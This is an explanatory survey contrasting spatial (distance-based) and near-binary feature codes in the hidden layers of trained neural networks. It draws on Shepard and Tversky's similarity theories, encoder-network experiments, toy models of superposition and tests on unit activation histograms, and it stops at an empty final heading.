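# Spatial codes and near-binary feature codes in the hidden layers of trained neural networks

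## What separates a spatial code from a binary feature code?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each one turns every input into a list of numbers. Training produces the rules for computing these numbers by adjusting a large set of weights until the network's outputs are right. To understand how a trained network works, one has to decide how to interpret these lists.

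A layer's activations can be read in two main ways. On the spatial account, they are the coordinates of a point, and their meaning lies in the point's region and its distance and direction from other points. On the feature account, they record which features of the input are present and which are absent. Someone who reads a layer spatially will measure distances and look for clusters or curved surfaces, while someone who reads it as a record of features will look for values that switch on or off and try to name the features they represent. Both readings closely resemble psychological theories of how people judge similarity, and psychologists worked out many of the arguments decades before anyone applied them to large networks. Hahn (2003) and co-authors call distance in a psychological space and the matching of features the two classical approaches to similarity.

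### Units, weights and activation functions

A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result is the unit's activation. *The Connectionist Learning Of Mental Representation* (Lee, 1997) describes the standard picture for models of human cognition, in which input units receive information from the world, output units act on the world, and hidden units pass signals between them. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations vary from one input to the next.

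The activations of all the units in one layer, for one input, form the activation vector. In a layer of 500 units, this vector has 500 entries and is a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. Together, these axes are called the unit basis.

The activation function limits the values that a unit can take. Four are common:

| Function | Formula for input x | Output | Where it flattens |
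|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | between 0 and 1 | at both ends |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | between −1 and 1 | at both ends |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 or more | below zero only |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x | about −0.17 or more | far below zero only |

A sigmoid or tanh unit's output is close to one of two limits when its summed input is strongly positive or strongly negative. When the input is small, the output stays near the middle of its range and changes almost linearly with the input. A ReLU unit has a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, so "on" covers every value from barely positive to very large. A unit with any of these functions can be two-valued, but none of them forces it to be.

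Large language models use transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its result to this vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, while a feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, often four times as many, applies an activation function such as GELU to each, and maps the result back into the residual stream. The activation function gives each hidden unit's output a minimum value. An entry in the residual stream is a sum with no minimum or maximum, so there is less reason to expect a single entry to work as a switch than a single hidden unit.

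### Similarity as distance

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave the spatial account its most exact form, and Lee's thesis defends it at length. A procedure called multidimensional scaling takes ratings of how similar stimuli are, or counts of how often people confuse them, and places each stimulus as a point so that more similar stimuli lie closer together. For example, people judge red and violet to be more alike than red and green, even though red and violet light are at opposite ends of the range of visible wavelengths. The procedure therefore places the spectral colours along a horseshoe in two dimensions, with red and violet near each other, instead of along a straight line.

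Shepard proposed that similarity in such a space falls off exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d), up to the choice of scale. He supported this with data from many experiments and with an argument. Suppose someone eats a new kind of berry and it proves poisonous. They know that the berry lies inside a region of poisonous things, but not how far that region extends around it. The farther another berry is from the first in the space, the less likely it is to lie in the same region. Shepard showed that this chance falls close to exponentially with distance under quite different assumptions about how large such regions tend to be.

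The distance between two points x and y is usually defined as d = (Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|^r)^(1/r). Setting r = 2 gives straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Setting r = 1 gives city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, which, unlike Euclidean distance, depends on where the axes point. Lee reports that Euclidean distance suits stimuli that people take in as a whole, such as colours, and that city-block distance suits stimuli whose dimensions people can attend to separately, such as the size and shape of a figure.

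A layer can represent a point in a space directly, with one unit per dimension and each unit's activation as the coordinate. Values between the extremes then matter, because activations of 0.3 and 0.6 represent different positions along that dimension.

### Similarity as shared features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued against treating similarity as a distance. Any distance must satisfy three conditions: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no other distance is smaller; the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A; and the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C (the triangle inequality). Tversky thought the first condition problematic, the second apparently false of human judgement, and the third hardly compelling.

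Tversky's evidence against symmetry came from experiments. Two groups of 77 Israeli students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, people rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. When another group chose between two phrasings, 66 of 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". His only evidence against the triangle inequality was an example. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia politically, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

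Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, treats each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of two objects, their similarity is

S(A,B) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here A∩B is the set of features that both objects have, A−B the set that only the first has, and B−A the set that only the second has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is; in the simplest case it just counts them. The weights θ, α and β are nonnegative and vary with the task. Someone who asks how similar A is to B tends to focus on A, which makes α larger than β. Features peculiar to A then lower the score more than features peculiar to B. If the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its features, the difference S(A,B) − S(B,A) is (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)). The less salient object is therefore more similar to the salient one than the reverse, as in the ratings of countries.

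The model also did reasonably well on similarity in general. Forty people listed the features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated with their rated similarity at 0.68, and the number of distinctive features at −0.36. The model is weaker on where the features come from. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list of features in advance and independently of context. Tversky granted that any test of his axioms presupposes an interpretation of the features. Networks raise the same difficulty, because a researcher has to propose what the features are before checking whether a layer encodes them.

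Lee recounts how the psychologist Robert Nosofsky reconciled spatial models with asymmetric similarity judgements and failures of the triangle inequality. He attributed asymmetry to response bias, in which the points stay where they are but people favour some answers over others when they turn distances into judgements. He attributed failures of the triangle inequality to selective attention, which stretches some dimensions and shrinks others from one comparison to the next. For example, Jamaica and Cuba are close when people attend to geography, and Cuba and Russia are close when they attend to politics. Lee concedes that hierarchies are harder for spatial models to represent. In people's ratings, the word "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of 18 out of 20 particular fruits, but a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others in two dimensions and at most 11 in three. This limit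 is a problem for psychological maps with two or three dimensions, but it rises steeply with the number of dimensions, so it hardly constrains a hidden layer with hundreds of units.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, found these replies too easy. If attention can move wherever the data require, and nothing independent predicts where it will go, then the explanation comes after the fact. They added that the contrast model has the same fault, since it too fits failures of the axioms by adjusting its weights. They also noticed that nobody had stated exactly what the triangle inequality implies for similarities, as opposed to distances. With Shepard's law the step is short. Putting s = e^(−d) into d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C) gives

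s(A,C) ≥ s(A,B) × s(B,C).

They then tested this on 431 people, who rated pairs drawn from 40 sets of three items. Random ratings would break the rule about 25% of the time. People's ratings broke it significantly more often in 4 of 19 sets of countries and in 10 of 21 sets of other items. The rate for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia was 41%. When the researchers dropped ratings that made a violation impossible, the count for countries fell to 3 of 19, which is not clearly above chance. They had also picked sets that seemed likely to break the rule, so the study shows that violations occur but leaves open how common they are.

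The model that Yearsley and colleagues prefer is itself geometric. It represents concepts as subspaces and computes similarity by projecting a vector onto one subspace after another, which can violate the triangle inequality. The experiments therefore count against reducing similarity to a single fixed distance, but not against a spatial account that also uses directions and regions. All of this evidence concerns people. It shows which patterns each kind of code can produce, but not which kind a given network has learned.

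### Four letters on a cube

A small example shows how close the two accounts can come. Take the block letters E, F, L and I. All four have the same upright, and they differ only in whether they have a top stroke, a middle stroke and a bottom stroke. Three units can record the three strokes, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

E = (1, 1, 1), F = (1, 1, 0), L = (0, 0, 1), I = (0, 0, 0).

On the feature account, these codes are sets of strokes, and on the spatial account they are four of the eight corners of a unit cube. The Hamming distance between two such codes is the number of positions in which they differ. It equals their squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, because each entry contributes (1 − 0)² = 1 where the codes differ and 0 where they agree.

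| Pair | Differing strokes (also the squared distance) | Shared strokes |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 1 | 2 |
| L and I | 1 | 0 |
| E and L | 2 | 1 |
| F and I | 2 | 0 |
| E and I | 3 | 0 |
| F and L | 3 | 0 |

The contrast model gives the same numbers if θ = 0, α = β = 1 and f counts features. In this special case, which Tversky points out, dissimilarity is the number of strokes that belong to one letter but not the other. City-block distance also gives these numbers. If units run from −1 to 1, as tanh units do, every squared distance is four times as large, but the order of the pairs stays the same. Ranking pairs by distance therefore cannot show whether a code at the corners of a cube is a spatial code or a binary feature code.

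### Where the accounts part

The two accounts differ when the values between the corners carry information. With a cut-off at 0.5, the activation vectors (1, 1, 0.6) and (1, 1, 0.9) both contain all three strokes, so both stand for E on the feature account. On the spatial account they are different points, and the first is nearer to F than the second is. The vectors (1, 1, 0.4) and (1, 1, 0.6) are closer together than the first two, but the cut-off puts one with F and the other with E. If later layers respond in the same way to 0.6 and 0.9, the difference between those values is noise and the feature account is right. If the output shifts steadily as the value rises, the difference is part of the code and the spatial account is right.

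Sets of binary features can represent a quantity that varies by degrees, so such variation does not by itself show that a code is spatial. Tversky represented tones of increasing loudness as nested sets, in which each tone has all the features of the softer ones plus others. Three units can represent four levels of loudness as (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the number of entries that differ between two tones equals the number of steps between them. For pitch, where a higher tone is not "more" of anything, he proposed a chain of overlapping sets. In both schemes, the quantity varies in steps although each entry has only two possible values.

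The spatial and feature accounts can disagree even on 0/1 codes, because distance ignores shared features. E and F differ in one stroke, and so do L and I, so the two pairs are equally far apart. But E and F share two of the three strokes, while L and I share none, so the contrast model rates E and F as more similar whenever θ, the weight on shared features, is above zero. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, also captures this difference. On 0/1 codes it equals the number of shared features, which is 2 for E and F and 0 for L and I. Every unit in the network computes a dot product of its inputs and weights.

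Similarity in a feature code can also depend on the direction of comparison, whereas a distance is the same both ways. With θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, F compared with E scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, because F has no stroke that E lacks, while E compared with F scores 2 − 1 = 1. Tversky found this kind of asymmetry when 32 people watched block letters flash up in pairs, each for about a thousandth of a second, and said whether the two were the same. The viewers knew one letter in each pair, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained all the strokes of the standard.

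Asymmetry in a network's behaviour would be weaker evidence for a feature code than these results suggest. An attention layer scores one token against another with a dot product, but it first applies different weights to each token. The score of token A for token B can therefore differ from the score of B for A, even when the vectors are graded.

### Graded, distributed, aligned: three separate questions

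Neural codes can differ in three independent ways: which values the units take, how many units represent each item, and whether the features line up with the units. Discussions often combine these differences, grouping "binary", "local" and "one feature per unit" together and treating "continuous", "distributed" and "spread across units" as the opposite.

Graded and near-binary codes differ only in the values their units take. A code is graded if intermediate activations carry information, and near-binary if each unit's activations are close to one of two levels. Any layer can be reduced to two values by keeping only its sign code, which records which units are positive, but this does not make the original code near-binary.

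How widely a code spreads across units is a separate question. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. They call it distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. The letter code above is slightly distributed, because E uses three units and the unit for the top stroke serves both E and F. A local code for the same letters would need four units, one per letter. The units in a local code can also take more than two values, since a unit that responds only to faces could respond more strongly to clearer faces.

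Coarse coding, the central example in Hinton and colleagues' chapter, is a fully distributed code whose units are only ever on or off. The task is to record the position of a dot on a plane. A local scheme divides the plane into small cells and gives each cell its own unit. Its accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units, so doubling the accuracy takes four times as many units. In coarse coding, each unit instead covers a large circular zone that overlaps with others, and it is on whenever the dot is inside that zone, so a single dot switches on many units. The code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones make each unit less precise about the dot's position, but they make the whole pattern more accurate because any path across the plane crosses more edges. With n units and zones of radius r, accuracy is proportional to n × r. In k dimensions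 it is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

The scheme fails when many dots crowd together, and it works well only if the right response to a dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. But it shows that one layer can be both a spatial code and a binary feature code. Each unit records a binary feature, whether the dot is in that unit's zone. Nearby dots switch on nearly the same units, so over short ranges the Hamming distance between two codes tracks the distance between the dots.

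Hinton and colleagues also trained a network of on/off units to link 20 written words to meanings, where each meaning was a random set of semantic features. The word patterns passed through a middle layer of 20 units, where each word involved many units and each unit many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised errors slightly on several words, whereas in a local code it would have wiped out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit removed, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word.

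The term "distributed" has caused confusion. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* follows the philosopher Tim van Gelder and separates several senses: a code may be extended (many units per item), coarse (broad, overlapping responses) or superposed (the same units serve many items). Sets of features count as superposed because one feature can belong to many concepts. Finding that a layer is distributed therefore does not favor the spatial account over the feature account.

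A feature may correspond to a direction that runs diagonally across many units instead of lying along a single unit's axis. If the letter cube is rotated in this way, every Euclidean distance stays the same, but the individual units no longer take just two values. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) uses this idea in a layer where each feature is a learned direction, and an object has the feature if the dot product of its vector with that direction is positive. Membership is binary, but the size of the dot product still counts as the amount of the feature, so the layer applies Tversky's formula to graded vectors and training can adjust the layer.

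Replacing the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with the new layer raised accuracy on a test of bird species from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network was frozen. When the whole pretrained network could adapt, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%. The new layer is also non-linear, unlike the one it replaced, so the larger gain may not come from feature matching itself. Results with the language model GPT-2 were also mixed. In one comparison of models trained from scratch on a small body of text, the new layers cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 136.0 to 125.9 with about a third fewer parameters. In one of two comparisons that started from the pretrained model, the ordinary output layer did slightly better, with a perplexity of 19.99 against 20.46.

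## What codes do small networks find when every activation can be plotted?

The psychological experiments could not show which kind of code a network learns, but if the hidden layer has only two or three units, we can see the code by plotting the activations. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several researchers trained networks of this size on the same simple task. Some of the resulting codes had their points at the corners of the activation space, some had points along its edges, and some formed a ring.

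### Copying a pattern through a narrow layer

In the encoder task, a network with N inputs and N outputs has to copy its input to its output through a small hidden layer. It trains on N one-hot patterns, each with one unit set to 1 and the rest set to 0. An 8-3-8 encoder has eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Three two-valued units have 2³ = 8 possible codes, just enough to give each pattern its own. One-hot patterns all differ from one another equally, so any arrangement in the hidden layer comes from the training and the architecture, not from similarities in the data.

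In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the task to test backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output error. They expected binary codes and often got them. But in the 8-3-8 run they printed, only four of the patterns had codes at corners of the cube: (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The other four each had one unit at an intermediate value: (0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5). The first four codes are the corners of one face of the cube, and the other four are the midpoints of the opposite face's edges.

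A second experiment forced a hidden unit to use intermediate values. Four two-bit inputs had to pass through a single hidden unit, then a layer of four more hidden units, then four outputs. After 5,226 presentations, the single unit took the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the next layer turned each value back into a distinct pattern. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that hidden units tend towards extreme values but can learn graded ones when the problem requires them. They thought the tendency probably came from the sigmoid, since larger summed inputs push its output towards 0 or 1. A unit that must produce intermediate values needs incoming weights of moderate size.

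### From corners to a circle

In *Analysis of the Internal Representations in Neural Networks for Machine Intelligence* (1991), Chan systematically varied the encoder task and plotted the hidden layer each time. Chan trained the networks until the total error fell below 0.1%, then repeated the training with different starting weights and training settings to see which layouts recurred.

| Network | Training patterns | Layout in the hidden layer |
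|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 4 one-hot | Near the four corners of the square |
| 8-3-8 | 8 one-hot | Usually the corners of the cube, sometimes with points moved onto edges |
| 16-4-16 | 16 one-hot | Almost never binary |
| 6-2-6 and 8-2-8 | 6 or 8 one-hot | Roughly a circle |
| 8-4-2-4-8, middle layer | 8 one-hot | Spread over the whole square |
| 4-2-4 | 4 patterns with two units on | Near the four corners |
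| 4-2-4 | 5 patterns with two units on | One point at the centre, the others around it |
| 4-2-4 | 6 patterns with two units on | Training failed |

In the first three networks, a binary code was always possible because the hidden layer had exactly as many corners as patterns. Yet binary codes became rarer as the layer grew. Chan suggested that extra hidden units give the points more freedom to spread out. The paper gives no run counts and reports only that the binary 8-3-8 layout was the most common and the alternatives were much less likely. It also doesn't show whether longer training would have moved more points to the corners.

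Two hidden units cannot give each of six or eight patterns its own binary code, because a square has only four corners. The patterns' hidden activations settled into a ring instead, which is a graded code in the strict sense. Replacing each activation in the 8-2-8 network with 0 or 1 would leave at most four codes for eight patterns, so the output layer could no longer tell them all apart.

### Why a circle works

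A sigmoid unit outputs more than 0.5 when its summed input is positive. With two hidden units, this sum is zero along a straight line, so each output unit divides the plane of hidden activations in two. In the encoder task, each output unit must be on for one pattern and off for the rest, so its line must separate that pattern's point from all the others.

A line can separate one point from all the others only if that point is a corner of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. If the points lie on a circle, every one is a corner, however many there are.

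Suppose eight points lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, with the centre as origin. Neighbours are 45° apart. Take the output unit for one of the points and let its weights point in the same direction as that point. The position of any point along this direction is r cos(a), where a is the angle between the two. The unit's own point is at r, its two nearest neighbours are at r cos 45° ≈ 0.71r, and the other five are at zero or below. The point therefore leads its nearest neighbours by

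r − r cos 45° = r(1 − cos 45°) ≈ 0.29r.

A line at right angles to this direction, about 0.85r from the centre, separates the point from the other seven. The same construction works for every point on the circle. With n points the lead is r(1 − cos(360°/n)), which shrinks roughly with the square of n:

| Points on the circle | Gap when each output picks out one point | Gap when each output picks out half the circle |
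|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00r | 1.41r |
| 6 | 0.50r | 1.00r |
| 8 | 0.29r | 0.77r |
| 14 | 0.10r | 0.45r |
| 100 | 0.002r | 0.06r |

Kruglyak (1990) showed in *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem* that two hidden units are enough for any number of patterns. Phatak, Choi and Koren (1993) gave a geometric construction in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N* and proved that more than two patterns require at least two hidden units. With a single hidden unit, all the points lie on a line, and a cut-off can separate only the point at either end from the rest.

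Smaller gaps require larger weights, because the summed input has to rise by about 4.4 across the gap to raise a sigmoid output from 0.1 to 0.9. The activations lie between 0 and 1, so the largest circle that fits has a radius of 0.5. Eight points on that circle have a gap of about 0.15, which requires a weight vector of length about 30. Sixteen points require a length of about 115.

This makes the solution hard to learn even though it exists. Wiles (1993), in *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks*, reports that training time for encoders with two hidden units appears to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Training time grew only about linearly when the target for each pattern was instead a block of consecutive ones covering half the outputs. Each output unit then had to cut the circle in half, which leaves the much wider gaps in the last column of the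 table.

The circle depends on the output units taking their input directly from the layer. Chan's 8-4-2-4-8 network has another hidden layer between the two-unit layer and the output, which can combine several lines. A point therefore doesn't have to be a corner of the hull, and the points spread over the whole square. The four values that Rumelhart and his co-authors found on a single unit worked for the same reason. The shape of a code thus depends partly on how later layers use it.

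The same geometry explains why training failed with six patterns. These were all the ways of switching on two units out of four, so they formed three pairs of opposites, such as 1100 and 0011. Each of the four output units defines a line, and a straight path between two opposite points has to cross all four. Extending the path beyond either end crosses no more lines, because a straight path can cross each line only once. Both points must therefore lie in unbounded regions.

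Four lines create at most eight such regions, arranged in a ring, and each differs from the next in a single output. Only every second region can therefore have exactly two outputs on, so the ring can hold at most four of these patterns, or two pairs of opposites. A fifth pattern can take an enclosed region in the middle, as it did in Chan's plot, but no region remains for its opposite, so further training could not have produced the sixth code.

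### Pentagons in later autoencoders

Three decades later, regular polygons appeared in a different kind of small network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input, on artificial data. Each input entry stood for one feature. It was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

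h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the input, h the activation vector of the hidden layer and x′ the reconstruction. Column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction that feature i has in the hidden layer. The loss was the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance.

Several features can be present at once in this model, and each present feature has a strength. The hidden layer has no activation function, so its values are unbounded and there are no corners to occupy. Rotating the whole layout leaves the output unchanged, so the values of individual hidden units are arbitrary.

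In a network with five features of unequal importance and two hidden units, the layout of the features depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, the two most important ones took perpendicular directions and the network dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five appeared as the corners of a pentagon.

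The ReLU at the output explains why sparsity matters. If only feature i is present, the output for another feature j should be zero, but it is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢxᵢ + bⱼ). A negative dot product causes no error, because the ReLU turns it into zero. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features farther away. Only the neighbours interfere, and a small negative bias removes part of that interference. When several features are present at once, their interference can add up, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. A linear output would not remove the negative interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two features are stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any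 linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The pentagon is less stable than Chan's circle. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best layout became two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature left out. Six independent features did not form a hexagon, but three pairs of features that always occurred together did, with each pair side by side. The pentagon is probably less stable because this autoencoder can leave out a rare feature with little added error, whereas an encoder has to reproduce all six of its patterns.

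In a larger model with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the features formed small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others. The groups were arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, which consist of two squares with one turned by 45°. The 8-3-8 code that Rumelhart and his co-authors printed is nearly a square antiprism, but one square is smaller than the other. Elhage and colleagues warned that such structures may be partly peculiar to their toy model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, because the model is simple enough that the correct answer, one mechanism per feature, is clear in advance.

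*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) extends the circle argument to a general rule for classifiers. It defines the one-vs-rest distance as the distance from one point to the convex hull of all the others, which for eight points on a circle is the 0.29r found above. The rule applies to classifiers whose last-layer activation vectors and output weights all have length 1. Under certain technical conditions, Jiang, Qu and colleagues proved that the best layout makes the smallest one-vs-rest distance as large as possible, in the limit where the loss penalises only the narrowest margins. An image classifier with 100 classes and a ten-dimensional last layer came close to this optimum in training. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to end up near each other, and forcing a different assignment of classes to positions made the classifier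 worse.

In two dimensions, the optimal layout is a regular polygon for any number of classes. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, extended the known results to layers of d dimensions with between d + 2 and 2d classes. In this range, one optimal layout draws its points from the 2d ends of d perpendicular axes.

These results place the points on a sphere, but sigmoid units confine them to a cube, where the corners are farthest from the centre. When all eight corners of a unit cube are used, each has a one-vs-rest distance of about 0.58. The smallest such distance in the mixed code that Rumelhart and his co-authors printed is about 0.45. The binary code therefore has a wider margin, which fits Chan's finding that it was the most common outcome for eight patterns, although neither study measured margins.

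Correlations between features can produce a circle for a different reason. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU autoencoder on 12 features arranged in a cycle, with neighbours tending to occur together. With fewer than six hidden units, the features formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were all perpendicular. The researchers then used data recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words, appeared in each passage. The names of the months formed a circle, as they do in some language models, because January occurs more often with February than with August.

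In this case the overlap between directions helps the network. "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from one improves the reconstruction of the other. Chan's patterns never occurred together, and they formed a circle because the network had to keep them apart. A circular layout alone therefore does not show why the points are arranged that way.

### Features as overlapping regions

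One-hot patterns share no parts, but most real inputs do. Wiles and Ollila, in *Intersecting regions* (1992), trained a network on scenes with two locations. Each location was empty or held one object with one of three shapes and one of three colours. That makes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possibilities per location and 10² = 100 scenes. Twelve inputs encoded the shape and colour at each location, and the network had to reproduce them through 20 hidden units.

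Twenty dimensions are too many to plot, so Wiles and Ollila used canonical discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups chosen by the researcher. When they grouped the scenes by colour, the hidden activation vectors formed ten clusters, which fell into larger, overlapping regions. Every scene with a red object lay in one region, every scene with a blue object lay in another, and scenes with one of each lay in the overlap. When they grouped the same vectors by shape, they found another set of overlapping regions in different directions. A scene with a red square and a blue triangle therefore belonged to the regions for red, blue, square and triangle.

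A feature in such a layer is a region, and a conjunction of features is the overlap of their regions. The units don't need to be two-valued. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and later units classify a scene as containing red when h₁ + h₂ > 1 and as containing a circle when h₁ > h₂. The activation vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5) then both represent red with a circle, (0.4, 0.8) red without a circle, (0.5, 0.2) a circle without red, and (0.2, 0.4) neither. Both units take graded values, but each feature is either present or absent, depending on which side of its boundary the vector falls. With k features and k dimensions, k independent boundaries divide the space into 2ᵏ regions, one for every combination. With fewer dimensions, some combinations have no region, as happened with Chan's sixth pattern.

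As with coarse coding, the layer fits both the spatial account and the feature account, because the point's position determines which features are present. Moving the point within a region does not change the features that define that region, but it may change other features.

Wiles and Ollila contrasted this with an earlier way of reading hidden layers, which treats each cluster as one state of a finite state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them according to its input. Researchers had extracted such machines from networks trained on simple grammars, and some performed better than the original networks. But this reading treats the states as unrelated labels, so it loses any information in the distances between clusters or in how they group together. Each new feature also multiplies the number of states. If the background of the 100 scenes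 could be either blue or green, the machine would need 200 states instead of 100, while the spatial reading would need only two more regions.

Scenes with zero, one and two objects also lay in separate regions, although the task did not require the network to report the number of objects. Wiles and Ollila suspected that the large hidden layer had room to keep variation the task did not need, so they trained a 12-8-12 network as a control, and this separation disappeared. The number of objects was easy to preserve because the number of active inputs is always twice as large. A region in a wide layer may therefore be left over from the input, so finding it does not show that later layers use it. The analysis also looked only at directions in the space, so it does not show whether individual units took graded or near-binary values.

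Wiles later combined overlapping regions with the circle in a network with 42 inputs, six hidden units and 42 outputs. The network learned patterns made of three variables, such as colour, shape and size, each with 14 possible values. Training gave each variable its own pair of hidden units, as if the network consisted of three separate 14-2-14 encoders. Six two-valued units could distinguish only 64 of the 14³ = 2,744 possible combinations. The same number of graded units can represent more values per variable, but their activations have to be more precise.

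The arrangement also limits how later units can group the values of one variable. An output unit can pick out any colour together with any shape, but it may be unable to pick out red and green as a group. On a circle, a straight line can separate neighbouring points from the rest, but not two points that have others between them on both sides. In three dimensions, no arrangement of five or more points lets planes separate every single point and also every pair from the rest. More generally, results collected in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) imply that any number of points can be arranged in 2k dimensions so that a flat boundary can separate any group of up to k points from the rest. They also imply that fewer dimensions are not enough once there are more than 2k points.

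Units in the same layer can also differ in how many values they use. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes a network that learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Information about each person had to pass through six hidden units. After training on 100 of the 104 relationships, the network answered the remaining four correctly. One of the six units learned to encode nationality, which has two values here, and another learned to encode generation, using three values.

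## How can the two codes be told apart in layers too large to plot?

Researchers cannot plot a hidden layer of 300 units the way Chan plotted the encoder networks, so they either look at the values of one unit at a time or reduce the whole layer to distances, clusters or a few directions. Tests on single units can reveal a near-binary code only if its features line up with the unit basis. Tests based on distances work in any basis, so they cannot show whether the units are near-binary.

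### The values of a single unit

The simplest test is to run many inputs through the trained network and draw a histogram of one unit's activations. The activations of a graded unit spread over its range, while those of a near-binary unit cluster around two levels. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000) describes plots of either the unit's output or its summed input, before the activation function. The two can look very different. If the summed input to a sigmoid unit follows a bell curve centred on zero, the output has two peaks once the standard deviation of the input exceeds √2, or about 1.4. With a standard deviation of 3, about 46% of the outputs lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, although the summed inputs do not fall into two groups.

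Histograms also become impractical when a layer has thousands of units, so researchers fit a formula to each one. The usual choice is a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves):

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of activations in each component, μ₁ and μ₂ the centres, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) applies this test to each unit in the last hidden layer of several classifiers. It reports how well the mixture fits, how wide the two components are, and how far apart they are relative to their width. In networks trained with an added L2 loss, the components became narrower during training and the relative distance between them grew. A comparison architecture did not show this pattern.

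A single score from such a fit proves little, because the procedure returns two components for any data. If the components have equal weight and width, the mixture has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, but even a fully graded unit can pass that threshold. For example, if activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 are split at the midpoint, the halves have means of 0.25 and 0.75 and standard deviations of 0.14, so their centres are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A near-binary unit should score far higher, because its components should be narrow compared with the distance between them.

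For ReLU units, one component of the fit covers the spike at zero and the other covers all the positive values. This separates "off" from "on" correctly but doesn't show whether the positive values carry information. The width of the upper component is a better guide to that.

Researchers also use mixtures to produce a binary code. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) describes each histogram by six numbers (two weights, two means and two variances), then encodes an image by recording which component each activation belongs to. Like a sign code, the resulting code is not evidence that the original activations were near-binary.

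If training has drawn all the activation vectors of a class close together, each unit has at most one level per class. In a two-class problem, every unit that distinguishes the classes then has two peaks under either code, so bimodality helps tell the codes apart only when there are several classes.

### Bands between on and off

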